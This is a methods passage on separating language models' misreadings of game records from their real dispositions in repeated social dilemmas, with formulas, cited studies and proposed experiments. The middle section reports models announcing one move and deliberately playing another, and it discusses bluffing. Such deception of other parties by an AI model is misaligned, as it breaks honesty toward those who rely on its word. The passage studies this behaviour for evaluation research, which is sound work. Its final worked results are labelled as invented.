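The errors have a larger effect when both players make them. Suppose two strict tit-for-tat players each misread 1% of moves, and let *p*ₜ be the probability that a player cooperates in round *t*. It cooperates if the other player cooperated and it read this correctly, or if the other defected and it misread that:

*p*ₜ = (1 − ε)*p*ₜ₋₁ + ε(1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)

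Both players start with cooperation, so the solution is

*p*ₜ = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ᵗ⁻¹

With ε = 1%, this is ½ + ½(0.98)ᵗ⁻¹. The cooperation rate falls towards 50% for any misreading rate between 0 and 100%, but the speed differs greatly:

| Misreading rate | Round 10 | Round 25 | Round 50 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| 1% | 92% | 81% | 69% | 57% |
| 10% | 57% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

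At a 1% error rate, cooperation averages 72% over 100 rounds. An observer who plotted the decline could interpret it as eroding trust, even though both players follow the same rule throughout.

The decline is smooth only in the average over many games. In a single game, the players cooperate until one of them misreads a move, and then they take turns defecting. The next misreading either restores mutual cooperation or leads to mutual defection, depending on who makes it. About 14% of 100-round games contain no misreading. In a very long game, the players spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four combinations of moves, and earn an average of 2.25 points per round instead of 3.

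Sorting the rounds by the opponent's last move, as in the previous section, would show that neither player changed strategy. In every part of the game, both cooperate after 99% of the opponent's cooperations and 1% of the opponent's defections.

Forgiving some defections nearly cancels the effect of misreading moves. If both players misread 1% of moves but forgive a third of the defections they notice, their cooperation rate settles at about 98%. A low cooperation rate between two copies of a model can therefore mean that the model often misreads moves, or that it rarely misreads them but never forgives.

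### Memory errors in theory and in people

In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) simulated players who can adapt to their own bad memory. The players take part in two repeated games at once and gradually switch to strategies that earn more. They sometimes swap the two games in memory, so that a partner's defection in one seems to have happened in the other. Unlike misreading a move as its opposite, a swap has no effect if the player met the same move in both games.

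Swaps slightly lowered cooperation when players had a different partner in each game, since players sometimes punished the wrong person, but raised it when they had the same partner in both. Players with the same partner learned a rule, which was to cooperate fully only if that partner had cooperated in both games. Under this rule, it doesn't matter which game a defection happened in.

Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, also simulated people who play two games at once, but placed them in social networks. They found more cooperation when errors in recalling past moves were relatively rare and the two networks overlapped enough. A language model in a typical test cannot adapt in a comparable way, because its weights stay fixed and nobody tells it how often it misreads past moves.

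Rossetti and colleagues also ran an experiment with 316 students in Britain, who played for at least 20 rounds. In the game with the higher reward for cooperation, students who played only that game cooperated 78.6% of the time. Among students who also played a second game, the rate was 60.5% when they had the same partner in both games and 62.4% when they had different partners. The gap was already there in the first round, when there was nothing to remember, so the burden of remembering two games can't fully explain it.

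The formulas above show how much the students' choices leave open. Among those with different partners, Rossetti and colleagues estimate for the same game that people cooperated 84% of the time after only the partner in that game had cooperated, and about 20% of the time after neither partner had. With equal error rates for both kinds of move, anything from a perfect memory to a misremembering rate of about 17% fits these figures. At 17%, the underlying rule would be almost strict tit-for-tat. (This treats the averages as if they described one person, so it is only a rough illustration.)

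People make many such errors when they keep track of several partners. Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens (2011), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, report that an earlier study by Stevens and colleagues found high error rates even when people only had to remember each partner's last action. When Stevens and colleagues added these errors to an evolutionary simulation, cooperation fell sharply.

Volstorf and colleagues had 126 people play the prisoner's dilemma ten times with each of 20 computer partners, some of which always defected while the others played tit-for-tat. The participants then classified the partners as cooperators or defectors. They were better at remembering whichever type was rarer in their group, both ten minutes and a week later. So people can make more errors about one type of partner than the other, and which type can depend on the mix of partners they have played.

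Volstorf and colleagues had to exclude 27 participants who almost never cooperated with the tit-for-tat partners. These partners mostly defected in return and looked much like the real defectors, so a low memory score would have reflected the participants' own play as much as their memory.

These human error rates should not be used as estimates for language models, because the participants had to remember 20 histories, while a model usually has the record in its prompt. But comparisons between models and people should account for errors by both, since a person who seems forgiving may have forgotten the offence.

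### What scores and fitted strategies absorb

The usual measures of disposition count misreadings as choices. A strict tit-for-tat player who misreads 10% of moves would get about 0.9 instead of 1 on the retaliation score used by Fontana and colleagues. Errors distort a yes-or-no measure much more, such as whether a player was ever the first to defect. A tit-for-tat player who misreads 1% of moves has only a 37% chance of never defecting first over 100 rounds with a partner who always cooperates.

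A common alternative is to fit known strategies to the log and allow for some errors. The researcher assumes that the player follows a strategy but makes the opposite move with probability η (eta) in each round. If the moves differ from the strategy in *k* of *n* rounds, the probability of the log is η*ᵏ*(1 − η)*ⁿ*⁻*ᵏ*, which is highest at η = *k*/*n*. The researcher then picks the strategy that makes the log most probable.

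This works well for tit-for-tat with a constant misreading rate. Each misreading produces one wrong move, so η is close to ε and the label is right. But η also includes the effects of random word sampling, parser failures and deliberate exceptions to the rule, so its size is weak evidence about any one of them.

The method can badly misjudge a player's strategy when a single misreading has lasting effects. For example, a grim-trigger player might face a partner that always cooperates. The player reads only the newest move and keeps a note of whether the partner has ever defected. In round 21, it misreads the partner's last move and then defects until round 100. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and always cooperate all predict cooperation in every round, so each is wrong 80 times. Always defect is wrong only 20 times. The best fit is therefore "always defect with 20% errors", even though the player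 would have cooperated throughout if it had read that one move correctly.

A constant error term also fails if errors become more common as the game goes on. Suppose a tit-for-tat player's misreading rate rises steadily from 0 to 20% over 100 rounds. The fitted error rate is about 10%, which looks harmless. But if the researcher analyses the halves separately, measured reciprocity drops from about 90 points to about 70. Sorting the rounds by the opponent's last move doesn't help this time, because the player responds differently to the same move in the second half, just as a player who had changed strategy would.

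Errors can grow in this way even if the misreading rate per move is constant. For example, the grim-trigger player from an earlier section rereads the whole history each round and misreads 0.1% of moves. Against a partner who always cooperates, it defects in 2.4% of the first 50 rounds and 7.2% of the last 50, when it has more moves to misread. A player who needs only the latest move does not make more errors as the game goes on, unless a longer prompt makes that move harder to read.

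Some researchers fit a "rationality" parameter, λ (lambda), instead of an error rate. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff). At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If a player misreads the history but picks the best action given that misreading, the estimate of λ would be too low, because the researcher calculates expected payoffs from the actual history.

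The value also depends on what the researcher thinks the player should want. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) obtained λ = 0 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma for all six models with usable data. Taken literally, this means the models chose cooperation and defection with equal probability, yet 89% to 95% of the usable replies were cooperative, depending on the round. This is probably because the payoff formula gives so little weight to the future that, with a cooperative partner, it favours defection from the second round onward. The method then treats steady cooperation as a long series of mistakes and gives λ its lowest allowed value, zero. Pechon-Elkins and Chun no longer treat λ as a measure of rationality.

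### Errors made by the software

Pechon-Elkins and Chun wrote their paper to correct an earlier version of their study, after comparing its results with the models' raw replies. The study covers 1,855 games played in February 2026 by seven mostly small models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Many of the errors they found had nothing to do with how the models read or reasoned.

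Every prisoner's dilemma game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt gave only the number of the current round. The first version of their paper instead described games of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, in which the players knew the maximum. This difference changes how to interpret late cooperation, because the models could not know that round 15 was the last.

A limit on the length of replies did more damage. Each reply could have at most 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 often used them all up before it gave an answer, and the parser recorded the empty reply as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the effect on the average of all seven models:

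| Rounds | Cooperation as recorded | Cooperation in non-empty replies | Empty replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89.7% | 94.5% | 5.1% |
| 5–6 | 82.0% | 93.8% | 12.6% |
| 9–10 | 76.1% | 89.4% | 14.9% |
| 11–15 | 76.0% | 89.5% | 15.1% |

Almost all the empty replies came from Kimi K2, so the published counts imply that about 30% of its replies were empty in the first two rounds and about 90% by rounds 9 and 10, perhaps because it reasoned for longer as the record grew. In the log, this looks as if Kimi K2 was fairly cooperative at first and then started defecting. The first version of the study credited it with "strategic defection timing", a claim that Pechon-Elkins and Chun have now withdrawn.

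Removing the empty replies doesn't fully correct the data. Kimi K2's false defections appeared in the other models' records, and those models may have retaliated. Any retaliatory moves were genuine replies, so they remain in the corrected average and may account for some of that average's fall from 94.5% to 89.4%. Excluding them would require dropping every game Kimi K2 played.

Software errors can also make a model look better than it is. The study included an auction in which two players submit secret bids and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. In equilibrium, each player bids half of what the item is worth to it. When the parser found no usable bid, it entered this equilibrium bid instead. It did so for 88.8% of Kimi K2's auction replies, so the model appeared to bid perfectly when it had mostly failed to answer. In other cases, the parser took the first number it found in the text,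 which overwrote 1% to 11% of the bids of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The code that analysed the logs also had an error that affected the results of a bluffing game, in which players receive a secret number and may claim a higher one. Pechon-Elkins and Chun reported that bluffing disappeared completely when they rewrote the prompt in two styles that were more neutral. But the code read a field that the new prompts had left empty, and it recorded the missing data as zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 actually bluffed about as often as before, in 58% to 59% of rounds with a low number, and GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 65% to 67% of such rounds, up from 8%.

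### Planned and unplanned breaches of a promise

A broken promise seems to be better evidence of a model's disposition than a single defection, though the model may also have lost track of what it promised. *When Agents Lie* offers a way to check, because each agent in its experiments makes a private plan and a public announcement before it acts. Each game had five agents and lasted ten rounds, and the models used were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

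The study calls a breach premeditated if the agent planned one action, announced another and then carried out its plan. A breach is impulsive if the agent announced what it had planned but then did something else. A model that forgets its plan at the last step should mostly commit impulsive breaches, since it is unlikely to carry out the plan reliably.

Here are the results for two of the six games, from groups of five identical models:

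| Game and model | Kept its announcement | Premeditated breach | Impulsive breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 96.6% | 0.1% |
| Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick | 1.6% | 98.2% | 0.2% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 1.3% | 27.9% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.1% | 27.5% | 34.4% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick | 34.3% | 57.2% | 8.5% |

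In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. The expensive dish always leaves a diner $3.80 better off, so the others' announcements give no selfish reason to change plans. The models' final choices matched their private plans in at least 99.4% of cases. A general tendency to lose track of their plans or announcements should have appeared in this game.

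In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses $5 if nobody volunteers, but a player who lets someone else volunteer gains $1. An agent that has promised to volunteer and then hears others promise the same has a good reason to back out. The many impulsive breaches in this game may therefore be responses to new information. The study doesn't test this directly, and some breaches could be lapses.

The final prompt also repeats the agent's own plan and announcement, so the agent is unlikely to forget them within a round. But nobody asked the agents what they had promised, so the study can't rule out that they sometimes misread the reminder.

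Forgetting between rounds is much harder to rule out. The planning prompt includes the agent's notes on how much it trusts each of the others, but no list of earlier moves, so an agent may not know that it broke its promise in the previous round. Its notes on the others may also be wrong, and the study doesn't check them against what happened. GPT-5.2's breach rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10% in the first round to between 31% and 38% from the fourth round on. The study suggests that GPT-5.2 learned to leave the volunteering to others, but errors in its notes could have contributed.

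The private plan is text that the model writes, so it may not reveal what produced the final action. The written definition of premeditation and the published formula also differ slightly in games with more than two actions, such as choosing how many tokens to contribute. The definition requires the action to match the plan, while the formula counts any breach in which the announcement differed from the plan. If an agent planned to contribute 2 tokens, announced 5 and gave 0, the breach would count as premeditated only under the formula.

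Even a planned breach can be unselfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick almost always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. All five copies did this and earned an average of 2.99 points, close to the 3 points for full cooperation. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often, but they ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points each. Counting only broken promises would make the two models look almost equally untrustworthy.

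### Does the cause of a lapse matter?

Someone working with a model may not care why it defects. If it defects because it consistently mistakes one cooperative move in ten for a defection, its partners lose as many points as they would if it defected on purpose. A person who keeps forgetting promises is unreliable, whatever their intentions. On this view, a consistent error is part of the model's behaviour, and correcting for it would misdescribe the model.

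This objection is right when the model, game and prompt stay the same. In that case, the rates in the log predict the model's play better than the corrected rates *a* and *b* do.

But researchers usually measure dispositions to predict what a model will do in situations they haven't tested, and then the cause matters. Consider two models that both cooperate after 90% of cooperations and 10% of defections. One is a strict tit-for-tat player that misreads 10% of moves. The other reads perfectly and chooses at random with those probabilities. Here is what happens when the record becomes easier or harder to read, if only the misreading player is affected:

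| Situation | Misreading tit-for-tat player | Accurate random player |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% |
| Clearer prompt, no misreading | 100%, 0% | 90%, 10% |
| Longer record, 20% misreading | 80%, 20% | 90%, 10% |

Testing the two players in a different game can also tell them apart. Higher penalties for defecting might persuade the accurate player to cooperate more, but they wouldn't help the other player read the record.

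A model that reads moves more accurately may cooperate less. The tit-for-tat player described earlier appears forgiving because it misreads 2% of cooperations and 20% of defections. If two copies play a long game and accidentally make the opposite of their intended move 1% of the time, their cooperation rate settles at about 87%, because they overlook many of the defections that would otherwise set off repeated retaliation. If a new version follows the same rule in the same game but reads every move correctly, the rate falls to 50%. Someone who had mistaken the old version's misreadings for a forgiving disposition would not have expected this drop.

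Errors in reading the history shouldn't be used to excuse every unwelcome result, however. Suppose a model cooperates after 60% of cooperations and 10% of defections. If it misreads both kinds of move equally often, its misreading rate can't be higher than about 14%. Even at that rate, it would still defect after 30% of the moves it correctly recognised as cooperation. Errors alone could explain the model's behaviour only if it mistook 40% of cooperations for defections, which researchers could check by asking it a few direct questions about past moves.

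## Experiments that separate errors from disposition

A player who makes a move that loses points in a repeated game may have misread the game's history, misjudged the opponent, chosen badly, or wanted something other than points. An experimenter can rule out some of these explanations by doing part of the player's work, such as telling the player what the opponent will do, and economists have tried this with people.

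### People against a known robot

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2024) had 100 students and 149 online workers play the prisoner's dilemma against a computer that followed grim trigger. They explained this rule to the players, who had to pass a quiz on it before starting. In every round, the screen showed the computer's move before the player chose.

Mutual cooperation earned each player 75 points and mutual defection 30. If only one player defected, the defector got 120 and the cooperator 15. As with the usual payoffs, cooperating throughout is better than defecting throughout if *p*, the chance of another round, is above 1/2. Switching between the two can't help, because *p* never changes and the computer never cooperates again after a defection.

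Everyone played 24 games, four at each of the probabilities 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7. A player who only wants points should therefore cooperate throughout eight games and defect throughout the other sixteen. Only 2% of the students and 3% of the online workers opened all 24 games with the right move.

This standard is harsh because one wrong opening is enough to fail. A player with an independent 85% chance of opening each game correctly would get all 24 right only 2% of the time. The students did respond to the odds, as the share who opened with cooperation rose from 10% at *p* = 0.1 to 76% at *p* = 0.7.

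More than half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which could only lose them points. Many others began by cooperating and defected later, apparently because they guessed that the game was about to end. Beliefs about the other player can't explain either move here, though in a game between two people a researcher might have taken the first for an attempt at reconciliation and the second for distrust.

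### A model may not want points

A prompt can describe the opponent's rule to a language model just as easily. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, did this in card games with betting, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The opponents were fixed programs, and in some matches the rulebook included a description of the program's strategy. For five games, the researchers calculated the best response and scored the models from 0 (the worst response) to 1 (the best):

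| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 come from sampling error. The two stronger models fell short mainly because they didn't know their opponent. Llama 3.3 70B did no better with the description, so it must have had trouble working out or playing the best response. But each match was a single deal, so the models had no long history to track.

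The player's goals matter more in the prisoner's dilemma. Duffy and colleagues paid people one cent per point in some of the games, and few people care about a computer's score. A model earns nothing from its points, and its training may have led it to act considerately towards any opponent.

This can make good play look like a mistake. Suppose a model values each of the computer's points half as much as its own, and the chance of another round is 10%. While the computer cooperates, defecting is worth 120 + 7.5 = 127.5 in that round, and cooperating is worth 75 + 37.5 = 112.5. Once the computer defects, cooperating is worth 15 + 60 = 75, and defecting is worth 30 + 15 = 45. The model's best plan is therefore to defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on. Duffy and colleagues count this pattern as an error.

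An experimenter can tell the model to maximise its own points and ignore the opponent's. This makes departures from the best play easier to interpret, but the experiment then measures how well the model follows that instruction rather than what it does by default.

A player who wants points should cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of social dilemmas, the models' cooperation in repeated games did not depend on the chance of another round. The models may not have been maximizing points, or they may have failed to use this probability. Because they played against other models, different expectations about their opponents may also explain the result.

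### Asking about the record in a separate call

To detect misreadings, an experimenter can copy the prompt at the moment of choice and replace the request for a move with a question about the game's history, like the comprehension questions of Fontana and colleagues. Asking it in a separate call keeps the question out of the game's prompts.

When a model is asked about the game's history in a separate call, it may not make the same errors as in the call that chose its move. Suppose a model playing tit-for-tat misreads its opponent's last move 10% of the time. If its errors in the two calls are independent, it will answer the question correctly for 90% of its wrong moves. It will answer incorrectly for every wrong move only if both calls repeat the same misreading. The answers are therefore better for estimating how often the model misreads a certain kind of record than for explaining a particular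 move. Asking the same question several times would show how often the misreadings repeat.

A model's answer to a question about its opponent's strategy can depend on when in its reasoning it is asked. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube found that the model's belief typically settled 29% of the way through its reasoning against an opponent that always defected, but only 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. They also deleted single sentences from the reasoning and measured how the model's later predictions changed. Unlike questioning the model, this can show whether a statement about the opponent influenced what followed.

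### Supplying the correct facts

The program can state the round number, the opponent's last move and the totals just before the model chooses, instead of asking the model for them. If the model then plays differently, it may have been getting these facts wrong, or it may have read them correctly before and now give them more weight because the prompt repeats them. A useful control is a line of the same length that repeats something irrelevant, such as one of the payoffs.

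If the model plays as before, misreading those facts probably wasn't the problem. The model could still have the wrong belief about its opponent or fail to act on the right one. The facts must also be the ones the strategy depends on. A grim-trigger player needs to know whether the opponent has ever defected, and it can't learn this from the last move or its own total.

### Replaying a record and editing a move

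An experimenter can test whether a model changes its strategy over time by showing it the same ten rounds twice, labelled once as rounds 1 to 10 and once as rounds 81 to 90. If the game has no known end, the model has little reason to choose differently under the two labels. Some prompts say that the game has 100 rounds, in which case a change near the end may be sensible.

This only works cleanly with a short history window. With a full transcript, the later prompt contains 80 more rounds, so its length and content also differ. *Coopshift* (2026) avoids this problem with a related design that keeps the record and the payoffs fixed and varies only the instructions for the current decision.

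A model may make the same move for different reasons depending on how much history it is given. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Llama-4-Scout's reasoning compared the gain from a lower claim with the risk of punishment when it had two rounds of history, but cited the unbroken record of cooperation when it had 80. Testing whether these reasons lead to different choices would require a history that includes a defection.

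An experimenter can also change a single past move. The table shows what three strategies would play in round 9 if the opponent had cooperated eight times, and after two possible edits:

| Opponent's record | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cooperations | C | C | C |
| Round 8 changed to defection | D | D | C |
| Round 3 changed to defection | C | D | C |

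Editing a past move in the game record shows whether that move affects the model's choice. If a move is changed to a defection and the choice stays the same, the model may have missed the defection, or it may have tracked it without changing its play. The model therefore also needs to be asked what the edited move was. The points and totals must match the edited record.

Edits to early rounds have another drawback. In the last row, the model appears to have kept cooperating after the defection in round 3, which neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger would have done. The model might infer that it has been forgiving all along. Only an edit to the latest round avoids this problem. There seems to be no published study that edits single moves in a repeated game.

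Records from real games are more natural than invented ones. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, comes with tournament logs that include every move and the models' reasoning.

### Strategies written in advance

A model can also write its whole strategy before the game and have a computer play it. The computer reads every move correctly and never changes the strategy, so tracking errors and drift cannot affect the result. Any odd behaviour must come from the strategy itself or from a mistake in turning it into code.

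*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this design with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model described a strategy in words and then translated it into a Python program. The researchers asked for strategies with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude, using four synonyms for each, and collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game.

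They then ran every program on all possible histories of a seven-round game with three opponents. A player only sees how many opponents cooperated, from none to three, so there are 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 histories. These are the average cooperation rates for collective and selfish programs:

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
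| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

In the public goods game, Gemini's collective programs were closest to a rule that cooperates only if all three opponents cooperated in the last round. The other two models' programs were closest to a rule that cooperates if at least one opponent did. Misreading the game history can't explain this difference.

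Three quarters of the 5,461 histories lead up to the last round, so the averages hide some of the other differences. Before that round, Gemini's selfish programs in the public goods game cooperated far more than the other models' selfish programs. Groups of only Gemini's selfish programs still did well, while groups of only GPT-5.4 Mini's earned close to the lowest possible total.

An earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma shows how such programs can reveal forgiveness. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, collected strategies from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, and had the programs play 1,000 rounds against each other. In some matches, the computer reversed each move with a probability of 10%. The table compares the average points per round of the programs that the models wrote when asked to be cooperative with calculated values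 for three simple strategies, each playing a copy of itself:

| Strategy | No reversals | 10% of moves reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cooperative programs | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative programs | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Always cooperate | 3.00 | 2.89 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 3.00 | About 1.3 |

The two models look the same without reversals, but with them GPT-4o's programs did better than tit-for-tat and Claude's did worse. This suggests that Claude's programs forgave less, though payoffs are only indirect evidence of that. Claude's programs often compared the two players' totals, so they may have been responding to those as well as to particular defections.

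A model might write an unforgiving program only because it is bad at planning. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) tested planning separately. It gave deepseek-v4.1-flash the payoffs, the probability of another round (90%), and a description of the possible opponents with their probabilities. The model had to write its strategy as a state machine, like those in Neyman's proof. All 20 of its machines earned the highest possible expected score. In 17 cases no well-known strategy was optimal, so the model couldn't have succeeded by recalling one.

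The main weakness of written strategies is that the model might not follow them in play. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment with messages between players, players who announced tit-for-tat before a game followed it in 95.9% of cases. But the GPT-5.2 agents in *When Agents Lie* broke 97% of their announcements in the first round of a public goods game and 5% in the last. Those announcements were public promises, which an agent may have reasons to break. Neither study by Willis and colleagues also had the models play round by round. A study could have each model write a program and play live, then run the program on the records of the live games and count the moves that differ.

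Variants of this design remove other sources of error. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), people picked a complete plan from a menu that included tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Giving models a menu would prevent coding mistakes but rule out any plan that isn't on it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the models could read their opponent's program, which reduces uncertainty about the opponent.

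### Testing the claim that a model is unforgiving

Akata and colleagues claimed that GPT-4 is unforgiving. Testing such a claim requires a definition. An unforgiving model can be defined as one that cooperates less than half the time after it has punished a single defection and correctly recognized that the opponent has gone back to cooperating.

The experimenter shows the model one of three records and asks for its move in round 6. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, with a 90% chance of another round.

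| Record | Opponent, rounds 1–5 | Model, rounds 1–5 | Tit-for-tat plays | Grim trigger plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | C C C C C | C C C C C | C | C |
| Opponent returned | C C C D C | C C C C D | C | D |
| Opponent still hostile | C C C D D | C C C C D | D | D |

In the last two records, the model's own moves are the ones that both tit-for-tat and grim trigger would have made, so they don't favour either strategy. The experimenter prepares 40 versions of each record, with different action names and layouts, and runs each version ten times in each of these conditions:

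| Condition | Calls |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt, all three records | 1,200 |
| Separate question about the opponent's last move, last two records | 800 |
| Correct last moves stated, "returned" record | 400 |
| Irrelevant line of the same length, "returned" record | 400 |
| Last moves stated and opponent's rule explained, "returned" record | 400 |

The model also writes 100 programs and plays 200 live games of 20 rounds against an opponent that defects once, between rounds 4 and 8, and otherwise cooperates. The live games show whether the model treats its own games the same way as the prepared records.

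Before analysing the results, the experimenter checks that each recorded move matches the model's raw reply, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun did in their audit, and drops every live game that contains an invalid move.

In an invented set of results, the model given the standard prompt cooperates in 96% of calls with the clean record, 45% with the "returned" record and 6% with the hostile one. The 45% appears to support the claim, but when asked about the opponent's last move, the model mistakes cooperation for defection in 30% of calls with the "returned" record, perhaps because it confuses the opponent's move with its own. It mistakes defection for cooperation in 4% of calls with the hostile record.

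Solving the earlier formulas for misread moves gives the probability that the model cooperates when it believes that the opponent has returned to cooperation:

(0.96 × 0.45 − 0.30 × 0.06)/(1 − 0.30 − 0.04) = 63%

If the calls are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 71%, so the corrected estimate contradicts the claim. (If the 40 versions give different results, the interval should be wider.)

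This correction assumes that the model misreads the record as often when it chooses a move as when it answers a question. Stating the correct last moves tests that assumption. Suppose this raises cooperation to 61%, close to the predicted 63%, while the irrelevant line leaves it at 46%. Then stating the moves probably worked by correcting misreadings.

The model may still defect because it expects another defection. In the last condition in the table, it is therefore told that the opponent plays tit-for-tat and defected in round 4 by accident. Cooperating from now on earns nothing in round 6, when tit-for-tat retaliates, but 27 points on average after that. Defecting from now on earns 10. Duffy and colleagues avoided tit-for-tat because cooperating after a defection can be the right move against it, but a test of forgiveness needs an opponent with that property.

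If cooperation rises only to 66%, a wrong belief about the opponent explains little of the remaining defection. If 61 of the 100 programs also forgive, the model's plans match how it plays with the aid. In that case, misreading accounts for about 18 of the 55 percentage points by which the model falls short of always forgiving, and most of the rest seems to be disposition.

Other patterns would support other conclusions:

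| Misreadings | Effect of stating the last moves | Further effect of explaining the opponent's rule | Written programs | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Model nearly always forgives | None | Forgive | Error |
| Few | Small | Small | Don't forgive | Disposition |
| Many | Model forgives more, but far from always | Small | Some forgive | Both |
| Few | Small | Large | Either | Wrong belief about the opponent |
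| Few | Small | Small | Forgive | Model doesn't follow its own plan |

If an irrelevant line affects the model's play as much as a reminder of the correct last moves, the reminder's effect is not evidence that the model misread the history, because the model is sensitive to any added text.

### Side effects of questions and aids

Asking a model questions during a game can change the behaviour the questions are supposed to explain. GPT-4 began to alternate in the Battle of the Sexes once it had to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own. Asking the questions in separate calls avoids this problem, but aids meant to help the model play have to be in the prompt that produces the move.

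When Ye and colleagues described the prisoner's dilemma in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by up to 19.3 percentage points. Calling a defection an accident could have a similar effect through its tone, apart from the information it gives about the opponent. An experimenter could check this by giving the same information in several wordings.

A side effect may also grow or shrink when the opponent can react to it. One change in the format of GPT-5.2's persona shifted its cooperation rate by an average of 27.1 points against fixed programs, but by 75.2 points against another copy of itself. DeepSeek V3.2's rate shifted less against a copy of itself than against fixed programs. A control that works with prepared records may therefore fail in games between models.

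Written strategies have a similar problem. The model writes them from a prompt that contains no defections, but in live play it chooses moves with a recent defection in its prompt. It may respond to a real defection more harshly than its plan specifies.

An aided model may also behave differently from the one people use. In the invented example, 45% is the better forecast for a deployed agent that receives the standard prompt, and 61% is better if its developer adds the correct last moves to every prompt.
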